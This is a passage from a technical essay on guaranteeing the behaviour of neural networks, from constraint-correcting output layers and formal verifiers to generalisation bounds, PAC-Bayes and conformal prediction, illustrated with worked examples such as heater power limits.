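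These guarantees don't cover whether the network recognises its images correctly. Suppose someone used this software to train a network on the three earlier examples of finding the larger of two numbers, and it learned to return the second number. Every array would have the right size and every step would be right, but the network would answer 2 for the pair (5, 2).

Conversely, a proof about a network may not apply to the program that runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes. Developers usually export a trained network to another format before verifying it, and the conversion can change its behaviour. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, and other researchers have exploited rounding errors to refute properties that a verifier had proved. *TorchLean* defines a network once, in Lean, and uses that definition to run, train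 and verify it. The proofs do not cover the fast routines for graphics processors, so users still have to trust them.

Verifiers can also have bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers it close to infeasible to verify a mature verifier directly, because the software is so large and complex. Instead, the verifier can output its proof, and a much smaller program that researchers have proved correct can check it.

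These problems affect the methods in this section to different degrees. Singh's solver finds weights that are small whole numbers, so rounding hardly matters. Christensen and colleagues run the actual network on every grid point, so their check includes any rounding errors, but the aircraft's computer must then produce the same results as the machine that did the checking. A proof based on exact arithmetic needs a separate argument that rounding can't change the sign of a score.

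### Why data are never scarce here

In all these cases, as with the larger of two numbers, the specification can label any number of examples. These results refute the claim that neural networks can't be proved fully correct, but Brinkmann was talking about applications with little data, and data wasn't scarce for any of these networks.

A network can learn an algorithm exactly from a small number of examples if whoever writes them already knows the algorithm. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that an idealised, infinitely wide network can learn binary addition exactly, with high probability, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. For 32-bit numbers, this is a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs. The examples encode the individual steps of addition, such as what to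 do with a carry, rather than randomly sampled sums.

When the right answers are already available, a network has to offer some other benefit. In collision avoidance, the hope is that it will save memory, which the simplified systems have not yet demonstrated. In compressed sensing, the hope is that it will save time. One of the networks finds the non-zero positions in about two milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while Bunel and colleagues say traditional solvers take seconds. Compressed sensing is also the more interesting case, because nobody has a table of answers. Calculating the measurements from a list is easy, but recovering the list from the measurements is hard. The network learns to recover lists by training on examples whose measurements were calculated from known lists.

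Developers of a new application with few recorded examples could use the same approach if they can write such a forward calculation, or a table or formula that covers every input. A team whose only statement of what counts as disease is a hundred labelled chest scans could train a network on them but couldn't use this approach, because the team would have no right answers against which to check the network on any other scan.

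## Networks guaranteed to meet a partial specification

Engineers can guarantee that a neural network obeys a written rule on inputs outside the training data, without relying on anyone reading its weights. They can add a fixed final layer that makes every output obey the rule, whatever the weights are, or train the network until a verifier proves that it obeys the rule. Both methods need only a partial specification. These guarantees are a reason to doubt Premise 4, which was that a network offers no ground for trusting its behaviour on such inputs. The premise is plausible because a network may have millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them.

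### A final layer that corrects the output

Suppose a network controls two electric heaters on one circuit. It receives the room temperatures and outputs the power of each heater, y₁ and y₂, in kilowatts. The circuit can carry 1 kilowatt, so the rule is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. Developers often train a network to follow such a rule by adding a penalty to the loss whenever its output for a training example breaks the rule. This makes violations rarer, but they can still occur, especially on inputs unlike the training examples.

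Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, guarantee the rule by correcting the network's output. Their method covers rules of the form

A(x)y ≤ b(x)

where x is the input and y the list of outputs. Each row of the matrix A(x) defines a weighted sum of the outputs, and the matching entry of b(x) is the upper limit on that sum. Both may depend on the input, so the heaters' limit could fall when somebody switches on a kettle. In the basic case, A is the single row (1 1) and b is 1. The correction has four steps:

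1. Take the raw output f of an ordinary network.
2. Calculate the violation v = max(Af − b, 0), separately for each row.
3. Find a change d that lowers each violated sum by exactly its excess and leaves the other sums alone, so that Ad = −v. The smallest such change is d = −A⁺v, where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of A.
4. Return y = f − A⁺v.

The proof relies on AA⁺ being the identity matrix, which gives Ay = Af − v. Each entry of Af − v is the original sum if that was within its limit, and the limit otherwise.

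Suppose the raw output for the heaters is (1.0, 0.6). The sum is 1.6, so v is 0.6. The pseudoinverse of (1 1) is a column with two entries of ½, so the layer subtracts half of v, 0.3, from each output and returns (0.7, 0.3), which adds up to exactly 1.

This proof holds for every input and does not depend on the weights, so it applies to a network with random weights as well as to a trained one. For this one rule, the network is correct by construction in the full sense.

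The proof requires two conditions. For every input, at least one output must satisfy all the rules at once, since otherwise no correction could succeed. A must also have full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, since otherwise AAᵀ has no inverse. For a network with two outputs, A can therefore have at most two rows, although each row can have both a lower and an upper limit.

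With several rows, the layer doesn't always make the smallest possible correction. Suppose the second heater can draw at most 0.8 kilowatts. The raw output (1.0, 0.6) respects that limit, so the layer must leave y₂ at 0.6 and take the whole excess from the first heater, which gives (0.4, 0.6). The output (0.7, 0.3) would also satisfy both rules and is closer to the raw output.

### What the correction costs

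Min and Azizan prove that their correction preserves a network's ability to approximate functions that obey the rules. If ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, then corrected networks can do the same for every function in that class that obeys the rules. Besides the two earlier conditions, the theorem requires a closed and bounded set of inputs and a matrix A that varies continuously with the input.

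The theorem holds because the correction is small whenever the raw network is nearly right. Suppose the ideal heater settings satisfy the limit and each raw output is within 0.01 kilowatts of its ideal value. The raw sum then exceeds 1 by at most 0.02, the layer subtracts at most 0.01 from each output, and each final error is at most 0.02. However, the theorem only establishes that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them, particularly with few examples.

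One of Min and Azizan's experiments did use few examples. They trained networks to reproduce a function of one variable between −2 and 2 from 50 labelled points, all between −1.2 and 1.2. The rules excluded certain output values in different parts of the range, and outside the range of the examples they were the only information about the function. The corrected network had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one trained with penalties. It never broke a rule, whereas the ordinary network's worst violation averaged 3.16 over five runs. The experiment shows that a written rule can partly replace missing data, but it used a single artificial function with rules designed to fit it, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about other tasks.

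A rule about a network's output can also guarantee that the system it controls stays safe. In another experiment, a network steered a simple vehicle around two elliptical obstacles. Each obstacle had a function h of the vehicle's state that was negative wherever the vehicle would be unsafe. The rule was that h could never fall faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of fall, so a vehicle that starts in a safe state stays in one. Because the vehicle's equations of motion are linear in the steering commands, this rule has the form A(x)y ≤ b(x). The corrected network broke no rule and had an average cost of 519, against 948 for a standard method that stays as close as possible to a hand-designed controller. An unconstrained network reached 422, but only by violating the safety rule.

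This guarantee depends on the equations of motion, which may be unknown in a new application. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) uses a version of the same layer with equations learned from data. Its networks estimate a system's hidden state from measurements, and the layer makes the estimation error shrink according to the learned model. The result applies to the real system only to the extent that this model is accurate. If the model were learned from few recordings, the layer could enforce its rule exactly and the error on the real system might still not shrink.

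### More rules and curved limits

Neither heater can draw negative power, so the specification also needs y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0. With these added, A has three rows for two outputs, so it can't have full row rank. Enforcing only the circuit's limit isn't enough, because it would turn a raw output of (1.4, −0.2) into (1.3, −0.3), making the second heater's power more negative.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove the rank condition. If the raw output breaks a rule, their layer considers every group of rules that is no larger than the number of outputs. For each group, it calculates a candidate output that lies exactly at the limits in that group. The three heater rules form six such groups:

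- The three single rules give (1.3, −0.3), (0, −0.2) and (1.4, 0), each of which breaks another rule.
- The three pairs give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are all permitted.

The layer returns the permitted candidate closest to the raw output, here (1, 0). Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate always satisfies every rule if any output does, so the guarantee is exact for any number of rules. They also prove that the corrected networks keep their ability to approximate functions. A candidate from a single rule could lie anywhere along that rule's limit, and a second trained network sets its position. (The numbers above assume that this network outputs zero.) The drawback is the number of groups, which can reach 616,665 with 20 rules and 10 outputs.

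Some limits are curved, such as a cap on a robot arm's total force, y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles such limits as long as the permitted outputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Its layer treats this set as the overlap of two simpler sets and projects onto each in turn, which brings the output closer and closer to the nearest permitted point. The layer stops after a fixed number of steps, at which point rules that require two quantities to be equal hold exactly, but the others hold only approximately.

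*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to curved rules, including those whose permitted outputs do not form a convex set. At each step, it replaces the curved limit with a straight one that matches it near the current output, then applies a correction like HardNet's. For the arm, a raw output of (1.2, 0.9) has y₁² + y₂² = 2.25. One correction brings this down to about 1.17, a second to 1.006 and a third to 1.00001. It never reaches 1, because each straight limit lies outside the circle. The full method also damps each step, which prevents it from getting stuck when several curved limits interact. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks below any chosen tolerance, but only under conditions that rule out outputs where a rule is still broken and no small step would help.

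The guarantee is exact for straight limits and approximate for most curved ones. A developer who needs strict compliance could enforce a slightly tighter limit than the real one, but would have to prove that the error after the last step is smaller than the margin between the two limits.

### Rules for classifiers

A classifier calculates a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest, so useful rules often concern the order of the scores. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) describes a final layer that enforces such rules. All but one of the safety properties that engineers wrote for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are rules of this kind, including the rule that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. When a network breaks that rule, the layer reorders the scores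 so that one of the four turns has the highest.

If the network's first choice is compatible with the rules, the layer always keeps it. The correction therefore can't lower the classifier's accuracy unless the rules contradict the labels. In tests on three data sets, the correction added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds, and this overhead doesn't grow with the network's size.

These layers check only one input at a time, but local robustness depends on the network's answers for many neighbouring inputs. Developers can build in a form of robustness by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. They divide each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a distance. The step that turns negative numbers into zero never stretches distances, so the whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

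Suppose such a network gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.8 and the next class 0.5. If the image moves a distance of less than 0.15, each score changes by less than 0.15, so "pedestrian" stays ahead. Computing this guarantee takes little more than a subtraction, but it covers only a small region. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.05 moves the image a distance of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, more than nine times as far. A low Lipschitz constant also makes it harder for the network to distinguish similar inputs that need different answers.

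### Training until a verifier accepts

For other properties that involve a whole region of inputs, developers can train a network and ask a verifier for a proof. The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic, which calculates the smallest and largest value that each unit could take. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two units:

h₁ = max(x, 0)
h₂ = max(1 − x, 0)
y = h₁ + h₂

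The property to prove is y ≤ 1.2, which is true because y equals 1 for every x in the range. But interval arithmetic only gives bounds of 0 and 1 for each of h₁ and h₂, and therefore y ≤ 2. It bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same x and can't be large together.

Splitting the range of x tightens the bound. For x between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same bound. With n equal pieces the bound is 1 + 1/n, so five pieces lower it to 1.2, which completes the proof.

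The bound is itself a formula in the weights, which means that training can lower it in the same way as the ordinary loss. Abstraction refinement-guided training (ART) makes use of this. It alternates between two operations:

1. Adjust the weights to reduce both the loss on the labelled examples and the amount by which the bounds exceed the limit.
2. Split the pieces of the input range that contribute most to the excess.

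When the excess is zero on every piece, the property holds for all inputs in the range, including those that no example came near.

The small network shows why both operations matter. With two pieces, the bound is 1.5, which exceeds the limit by 0.3. Training could remove the excess by multiplying h₁ and h₂ by 0.8 in the formula for y. But the output would then be 0.8 everywhere, and if the labels are 1, the network would be less accurate. The original network already satisfied the rule, and splitting the range further would have proved it.

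Another approach is to train the network, run the verifier, add any counterexamples to the training data with permitted outputs, and train again. Singh and colleagues found weights with a similar loop, but they had a complete specification and a finite number of inputs. With a continuous range of inputs, a new counterexample can always appear next to an old one. A partial specification also doesn't determine the label, so someone has to choose one of the permitted outputs.

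Leino and colleagues point out that repeated retraining requires too much computation to be practical for modern networks and isn't guaranteed to end. Methods that build the proof into training may also fail to converge. Verified training can therefore get stuck, just as a derivation can. An exact final layer always succeeds, but it is available for fewer kinds of property.

### Why exact verification is hard

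Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Once a verifier fixes each unit as active or inactive, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyse. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

Researchers are unlikely to find a fast method for verifying all ReLU networks, because deciding whether some input breaks a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, and that every other problem with quickly checkable answers can be translated into this one. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore also solve thousands of other hard problems.

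The translation is easiest to see for logical formulas. Suppose a formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For each clause, add a unit such as

max(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)), 0)

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network's inputs could also be fractions, so each variable needs a further check. The expression p − max(2p − 1, 0) equals p up to ½ and 1 − p above it, so it is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes all of these quantities zero if and only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always quickly prove that no such input exists, or find one, could therefore quickly solve any formula of this kind.

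NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a test set of 100 networks that encode random formulas in this way, with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have solutions. Three verifiers gave the correct answer for all 100.

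### What verifiers can handle

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier must either prove the property or find a counterexample. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew. There were 16 sets of questions in the regular track and nine in an extended track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 2,575 of the 2,699 regular questions, or 95%, and the least successful tool answered 41%. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

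α,β-CROWN bounds each unit by linear formulas in the inputs instead of by fixed numbers. In the example with two units, this preserves the information that h₁ is x and h₂ is 1 − x, so the verifier finds at once that their sum is 1. Where the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem, either by input range or by whether a unit is active.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools, with 24 sets of questions in the regular track and six in the extended track. α,β-CROWN won again, answering 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions (94%). This percentage is not directly comparable with the one for 2025, because several sets had moved from the extended track to the regular one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions with no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with the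 coding agent Claude Code.

The results of α,β-CROWN vary considerably with the kind of network:

| Test set | Parameters per network | Answered in 2025 | Answered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% |
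| Classifiers trained to be robust | not listed | not included | 63.3% |

The overall figures are better than these partly because of one set, which contributed 1,080 questions each year. Its networks classify sentences, but a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifiers analyse only the small network of about 4,000 parameters that follows. Without this set, α,β-CROWN's share for 2025 falls from 95% to 92%. The CIFAR-100 figures, however, understate what verifiers can do, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 set, removed the images that a basic method could already verify.

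A verifier can answer a question by finding a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the specification. Of the winning verifier's 2,575 answers in 2025, 1,082 were counterexamples. For ACAS Xu, 47 of the 186 questions had one, so these networks break some of the rules that engineers wrote for them. Verifiers once needed days for some of the ACAS Xu questions, and now answer each within two minutes.

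Some of the claimed proofs were wrong. In 2025, one set contained 50 questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples, yet NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. Another tool, NNV, appeared to prove 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, but when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences, counterexamples from other tools refuted 19 of those claims. The organisers want verifiers to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check.

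Robustness to small changes in an image is still hard to achieve and prove. For the last set in the table, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that uses interval bounds. One of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 66.0% both correct and robust when each colour value could change by 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification questions were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. These classifiers also learned from large data sets, and a robust classifier generally needs more examples than an ordinary one.

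### What the rule leaves to the data

The fourth premise is false as stated. A final layer or a verifier can establish a useful property of a network over a whole range of inputs without anyone having to understand the weights.

The number of training examples doesn't affect these guarantees either, provided that the property itself doesn't come from data. The heater layer would keep the circuit within its limit even with no training examples. The controller certificates in the competition have to hold for every state within the stated bounds, wherever the training examples lie. Local robustness is the exception because its regions surround labelled examples, so the property covers fewer regions when there are fewer examples.

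But a guarantee that needs no data can't replace what a network must learn from data. A network that ignores its input and always returns (0, 0) for the heaters never overloads the circuit or outputs negative power. It satisfies all three rules for every input, so a verifier would accept it, even though it never heats a room. Leino and colleagues make the same point about ACAS Xu when they write that "safety need not imply accuracy". The ACAS Xu network has to learn from examples which of the permitted advisories is right.

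Developers can sometimes write down this missing preference too. Min and Azizan trained a network to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints. They used 10,000 problems without solutions, because a formula scored each solution the network proposed. The network's solutions satisfied every constraint, and their average score came within about 1.3% of a conventional solver's. For the heaters, a similar formula might add up the cost of electricity and the discomfort of a cold room, if the developers also had a model of how the rooms warm up. Without such a formula, the network must learn from recorded examples which of the permitted settings to choose, and if it learns this badly from ten examples, it still passes every check.

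## How many examples a guarantee of accuracy needs

If recorded examples are the only evidence of which heater settings are good, nobody can prove that a network will choose well for every input. Statistics offers a weaker guarantee called a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the error rate on new inputs that holds with a stated level of confidence. It applies only if the new inputs come from the same source as the examples. Premise 3 was that a few examples give little information about the right output for other inputs, and we can use these bounds to calculate how little.

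### Testing on held-out examples

Suppose a team trains a pedestrian detector and then tests it on n images that played no part in the training. Let p be the detector's true error rate, the share of all images from this source that it would get wrong. If the test images are independent random draws from the source, the detector passes all n tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests, which is 5% when p is 9.5% and n is 30. So if a detector passes all 30 tests, either its error rate is below 9.5% or it passed by luck that had at most a 5% chance. Statisticians call 9.5% an upper bound with 95% confidence. For n tests, the bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. It is about 1% for 300 tests and 0.1% for 3,000.

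If the detector fails k of the tests, the bound is the largest failure rate p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least 5%. One failure in 30 tests raises the bound from 9.5% to 14.9%. This is the binomial tail bound, and no other bound based only on a test set is tighter.

The calculation doesn't involve the number of weights or anything else about the model, so a network gets the same 9.5% from the same 30 tests as a short program that people can read.

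Safety-critical systems usually need much lower failure rates. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets four levels for protective functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown. In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is less than about one per billion flight hours.

| Requirement | Failure rate must be below | Failure-free tests needed (95% confidence) |
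|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 29 |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 299 |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 29,956 |
| Catastrophic failure in aviation | 1 in a billion flight hours | about 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so nobody can establish the aviation figure for any system by testing. Thirty examples are enough only for the least demanding level, and a team that has only 30 images can't test on all of them because it needs some for training. If it keeps 20 for testing, it has ten left for training, and the best bound it can get is 13.9%.

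Real test sets often provide less evidence than their size suggests. Three hundred frames from one drive mostly show the same few pedestrians, so they are far from 300 independent tests. The examples may also come from the wrong source. The Covid-19 models that learned to distinguish adults from children could have passed every test on scans held back from the same collection. The bound would have been valid for that collection but would not have guaranteed accuracy in a hospital.

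### Counting the candidates

A team can use the same examples for training and for the guarantee if it accounts for the number of models it could have chosen. Suppose it tests 20 finished networks on the same 30 images and keeps one that makes no errors. The 9.5% bound no longer applies, because a bad network is more likely to pass by luck when 20 are tested than when one is. To correct for this, let H be the set of all models the team might choose, fixed before it sees the data, and let |H| be the number of models in H.

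1. A model with a true error rate above ε fits m independent examples perfectly with a probability of less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. The probability that at least one such model in H does so is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is below |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. To keep the risk of being misled at or below δ, require |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solve for m:

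m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Given that many examples, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that every model in H that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. For the 20 networks and 30 images, the exact expression in step 2 bounds the error rate at 18.1%, about twice the bound for a single network.

Training is a choice among far more candidates. A network of 1,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is 32,000 × ln 2, or about 22,181. The same calculation works for any model that a computer can store:

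| Model | Length in bits | Examples sufficient for 1% error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance | 0 | 300 |
| Very short program | 20 | 1,700 |
| Short program | 200 | 14,000 |
| Network of 1,000 weights | 32,000 | 2.2 million |

Each additional bit requires about 69 more examples. This gives some support to Brinkmann's preference for learning short algorithms, since a 200-bit program needs less than a hundredth of the examples that the network does. But it still needs about 14,000, which is not a small data set. With 30 examples, the formula gives an upper bound of 56% on the error of even a 20-bit program, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes/no question. (The approximation in step 3 is crude at such high error rates. Without it the bound is 43%, which is still useless for most purposes.) For the network, the formula gives 739, or 73,900%, a vacuous bound,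 meaning that any error rate satisfies it.

### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

These numbers of examples are enough for the guarantee, but a model may need far fewer to be accurate. A network of 100,000 weights would need about 110 million examples for the formula to bound its error at 2%. After training on MNIST's 60,000 images of handwritten digits, networks of that size typically misclassify about 2% of the 10,000 separate test images.

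The formula is so pessimistic partly because step 2 adds up the candidates' chances of getting lucky as if they never overlapped. But two networks with almost the same weights give almost the same answers, so they get lucky on the same examples. The formula also counts settings that training would never reach, and it has to hold for every possible source of data, including one with random labels.

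So a vacuous bound is not evidence that a network is inaccurate. A network trained on 30 examples may well be right 99% of the time, for instance because its layout happens to suit the task. But the developer can't establish this from the 30 examples, so the statistical half of premise 3 is a claim about evidence.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting every setting of the weights separately. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over networks. Training produces a second distribution Q, concentrated on networks that fit the examples, and the system draws a network at random from Q whenever it needs an answer. The price of learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is zero if Q equals P and grows as training moves away from the prior. If every network that Q might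 draw fits all m examples, one of the tightest standard bounds is:

average error ≤ 1 − exp(−(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m)

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to all settings of the 1,000-weight network. If Q is a single setting, the divergence is 22,181, the same as ln|H|. If only the first bit of each weight matters, Q can spread over all values of the other 31 bits, and the divergence falls to 1,000 × ln 2, or 693. About 70,000 examples are then enough for the 1% bound, instead of 2.2 million.

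This should appeal to anyone with little data, because every example contributes to both the training and the guarantee. But the formula also contains the term ln(2√m), which has little effect on the bound with 70,000 examples but a large one with 30. Even if the divergence is zero, meaning that nothing has been learned, 30 examples give a bound of 16.4%, whereas testing a fixed model on 30 examples gives 9.5%.

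Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, investigated whether PAC-Bayes can give a tighter guarantee than a test set when there are only 30 or 60 examples. They used artificial tasks in which each input is a single number and the answer is one of two classes. For each bound, they trained a separate learning algorithm on 80,000 small data sets to make that bound as low as possible. They then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new data sets, at 90% confidence.

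The test-set method trains on one part of the data and tests on the other. The PAC-Bayes method can use one part to choose a prior and the other to calculate the bound, while still training on all the data. Foong and colleagues tried various divisions. With 40% of the data used for the prior, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any test-set bound from the Chernoff formula, a common approximation that is loose for small samples. For one failure in 30 tests at 95% confidence, the Chernoff formula gives an upper bound of 17.7% on the failure rate, while the binomial tail gives 14.9%. The tightest guarantee came from the binomial tail, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, which for 30 examples means training on 12 and testing on 18.

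However, at the same 40% division, the classifier with the tightest guarantee had about double the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had learned from all the data. A developer with 30 examples may therefore have to choose between a more accurate classifier and a tighter guarantee. Even the tighter guarantee is weak, since 18 tests without a failure show only that the error rate is at most 12%, with 90% confidence.

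Foong and colleagues also proved that part of this gap comes from the method itself. The general theorem behind most PAC-Bayes bounds can't, on average, give a tighter bound than the formula without its ln(2√m) term. When Q equals P, the formula without that term is the same as the Chernoff bound, which is already looser than the binomial tail. Their experiment covers only very simple tasks, and both methods had an advantage that a new application would lack, because the learning algorithms could be tuned on 80,000 similar data sets.

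### Where a good prior comes from

A PAC-Bayes bound can only be tight if the prior already favours accurate models. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly the prior must favour them for one widely used bound. To certify an error rate of 1.5% on a task with 60,000 examples, such as MNIST, the prior must give a probability of more than five in a trillion to models that get fewer than 1.65% of the examples wrong. That probability is small, but a model that guesses every digit at random has a far smaller probability, below 10^−50,000, of doing so well.

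Researchers therefore usually train a network on part of the data and centre the prior on the result. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reviewed 14 published cases and found that in 13 of them, testing that first network on the rest of the data would have given a tighter guarantee. They suspect that in such experiments almost all learning happens while the prior is being constructed. This removes much of the attraction for small data sets, because the developer is again dividing the examples into two groups.

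One alternative is to choose the prior without using data and have it favour networks that can be compressed into few bits. Other researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds for deep networks this way, though they used large data sets. This approach relies on the assumption that good networks are compressible, much as the counting formula relies on a preference for short programs.

Recent mathematical improvements have not closed the gap. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) derives simple formulas that are always tighter than the ones they replace, with the largest gains when the network makes many errors on the training data. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives meaningful bounds for some learning algorithms where the original bound is infinite. But these bounds apply to the average over all data sets the developer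 might have collected, and a developer needs a guarantee for the one actually collected. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks were still much weaker than estimates from an ordinary test set as of November 2026.

### Letting the algorithm pick its training examples

Another way to use all the data starts from the observation that a model may depend on only a few of its training examples. If it learned from five examples and is right about the other 25, those 25 are almost as good as a test set. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe an algorithm that turns any training method into one of this kind:

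1. Start with an initial model and an empty training set.
2. Check the model on all the examples that are not in the training set.
3. If it fails on any of them, move the worst failure into the training set, retrain and return to step 2.
4. If it passes them all, stop.

The bound depends only on the total number of examples, the number in the final training set and the confidence level. It applies to a single fixed model, unlike the usual PAC-Bayes bounds. If the algorithm picks five of 30 examples for the final training set, the bound is about 40% with 95% confidence.

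A team that trained on five examples chosen in advance and passed 25 tests would have a bound of 11.3%. But a model trained on five arbitrary examples is unlikely to pass 25 tests, whereas Pick-to-Learn looks at all 30 examples and keeps adding them to the training set until the rest pass. Its bound is weaker because it must allow for any of the 142,506 ways to choose five examples out of 30. This matters less for larger data sets. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes Pick-to-Learn as very effective at producing tight bounds for deep networks.

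*Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) proves that better mathematics can't lower the 40% without further assumptions. The formula relies on one property, which is that leaving out any of the unpicked examples would not have changed the selection. Paccagnan and Tirlea constructed a source of data and a family of selection rules with this property for which the probability that the bound fails comes as close as desired to the permitted 5%. Any smaller number would therefore be wrong for some of these rules. To get a better guarantee from the same 30 examples, a developer must know more about the task or the training method.

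### Conformal prediction

The methods so far take a model's answers as they are and bound how often they are wrong. Conformal prediction instead fixes the permitted error rate and widens the answers until they meet it. For the lane-keeping network that estimates a car's offset from the centre of its lane, it works like this:

1. Take 100 calibration images that played no part in training and for which someone has measured the true offset.
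2. Calculate the size of the network's error on each image and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. To include the truth 90% of the time, take the error at position 0.9 × (100 + 1), rounded up. This is the 91st smallest error. Suppose it is 0.2 metres.
4. From then on, replace each estimate y with the interval from y − 0.2 to y + 0.2.

The coverage is the share of new images for which the interval contains the true offset. On average it is 91/101, or just over 90%, regardless of how good the network is or what its errors look like, but a bad network gets wide intervals. For a classifier, the answer becomes a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and a set that includes every class is always right but gives the car no useful information.

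The average is over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. As *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains, the guarantee strictly applies to a predictor that nobody has calibrated yet. Once the team has its 100 images, the 0.2 metres are fixed, and the coverage may be higher or lower than 90%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it varies. If the chosen error is the kth smallest of n calibration errors, and the errors vary continuously, the coverage follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. With 100 examples and a 90% target, about 46% of predictors have a true coverage below 90%, and about 10% have one below 86%. Under the same distribution, with 30 examples, one predictor in ten has a true coverage below 83%.

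Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a guarantee for the individual predictor, in which the developer specifies a minimum coverage and the confidence of reaching it. This requires choosing a larger error from the list. For at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, a team with 100 calibration images has to use the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. With 30 images it has to use the largest error, and with 28 even the largest is not enough. The minimum is 29 images, the same as the number of failure-free tests needed to bound an error rate at 10%, because covering all 29 calibration images amounts to passing 29 tests.

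The stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. If the largest of the 30 errors is 0.5 metres, the interval must extend 0.5 metres either way. That is too wide for the controller from the earlier example, which tolerates an error of at most 0.3 metres. Even an interval narrow enough for the controller would miss the true offset on up to one image in ten.

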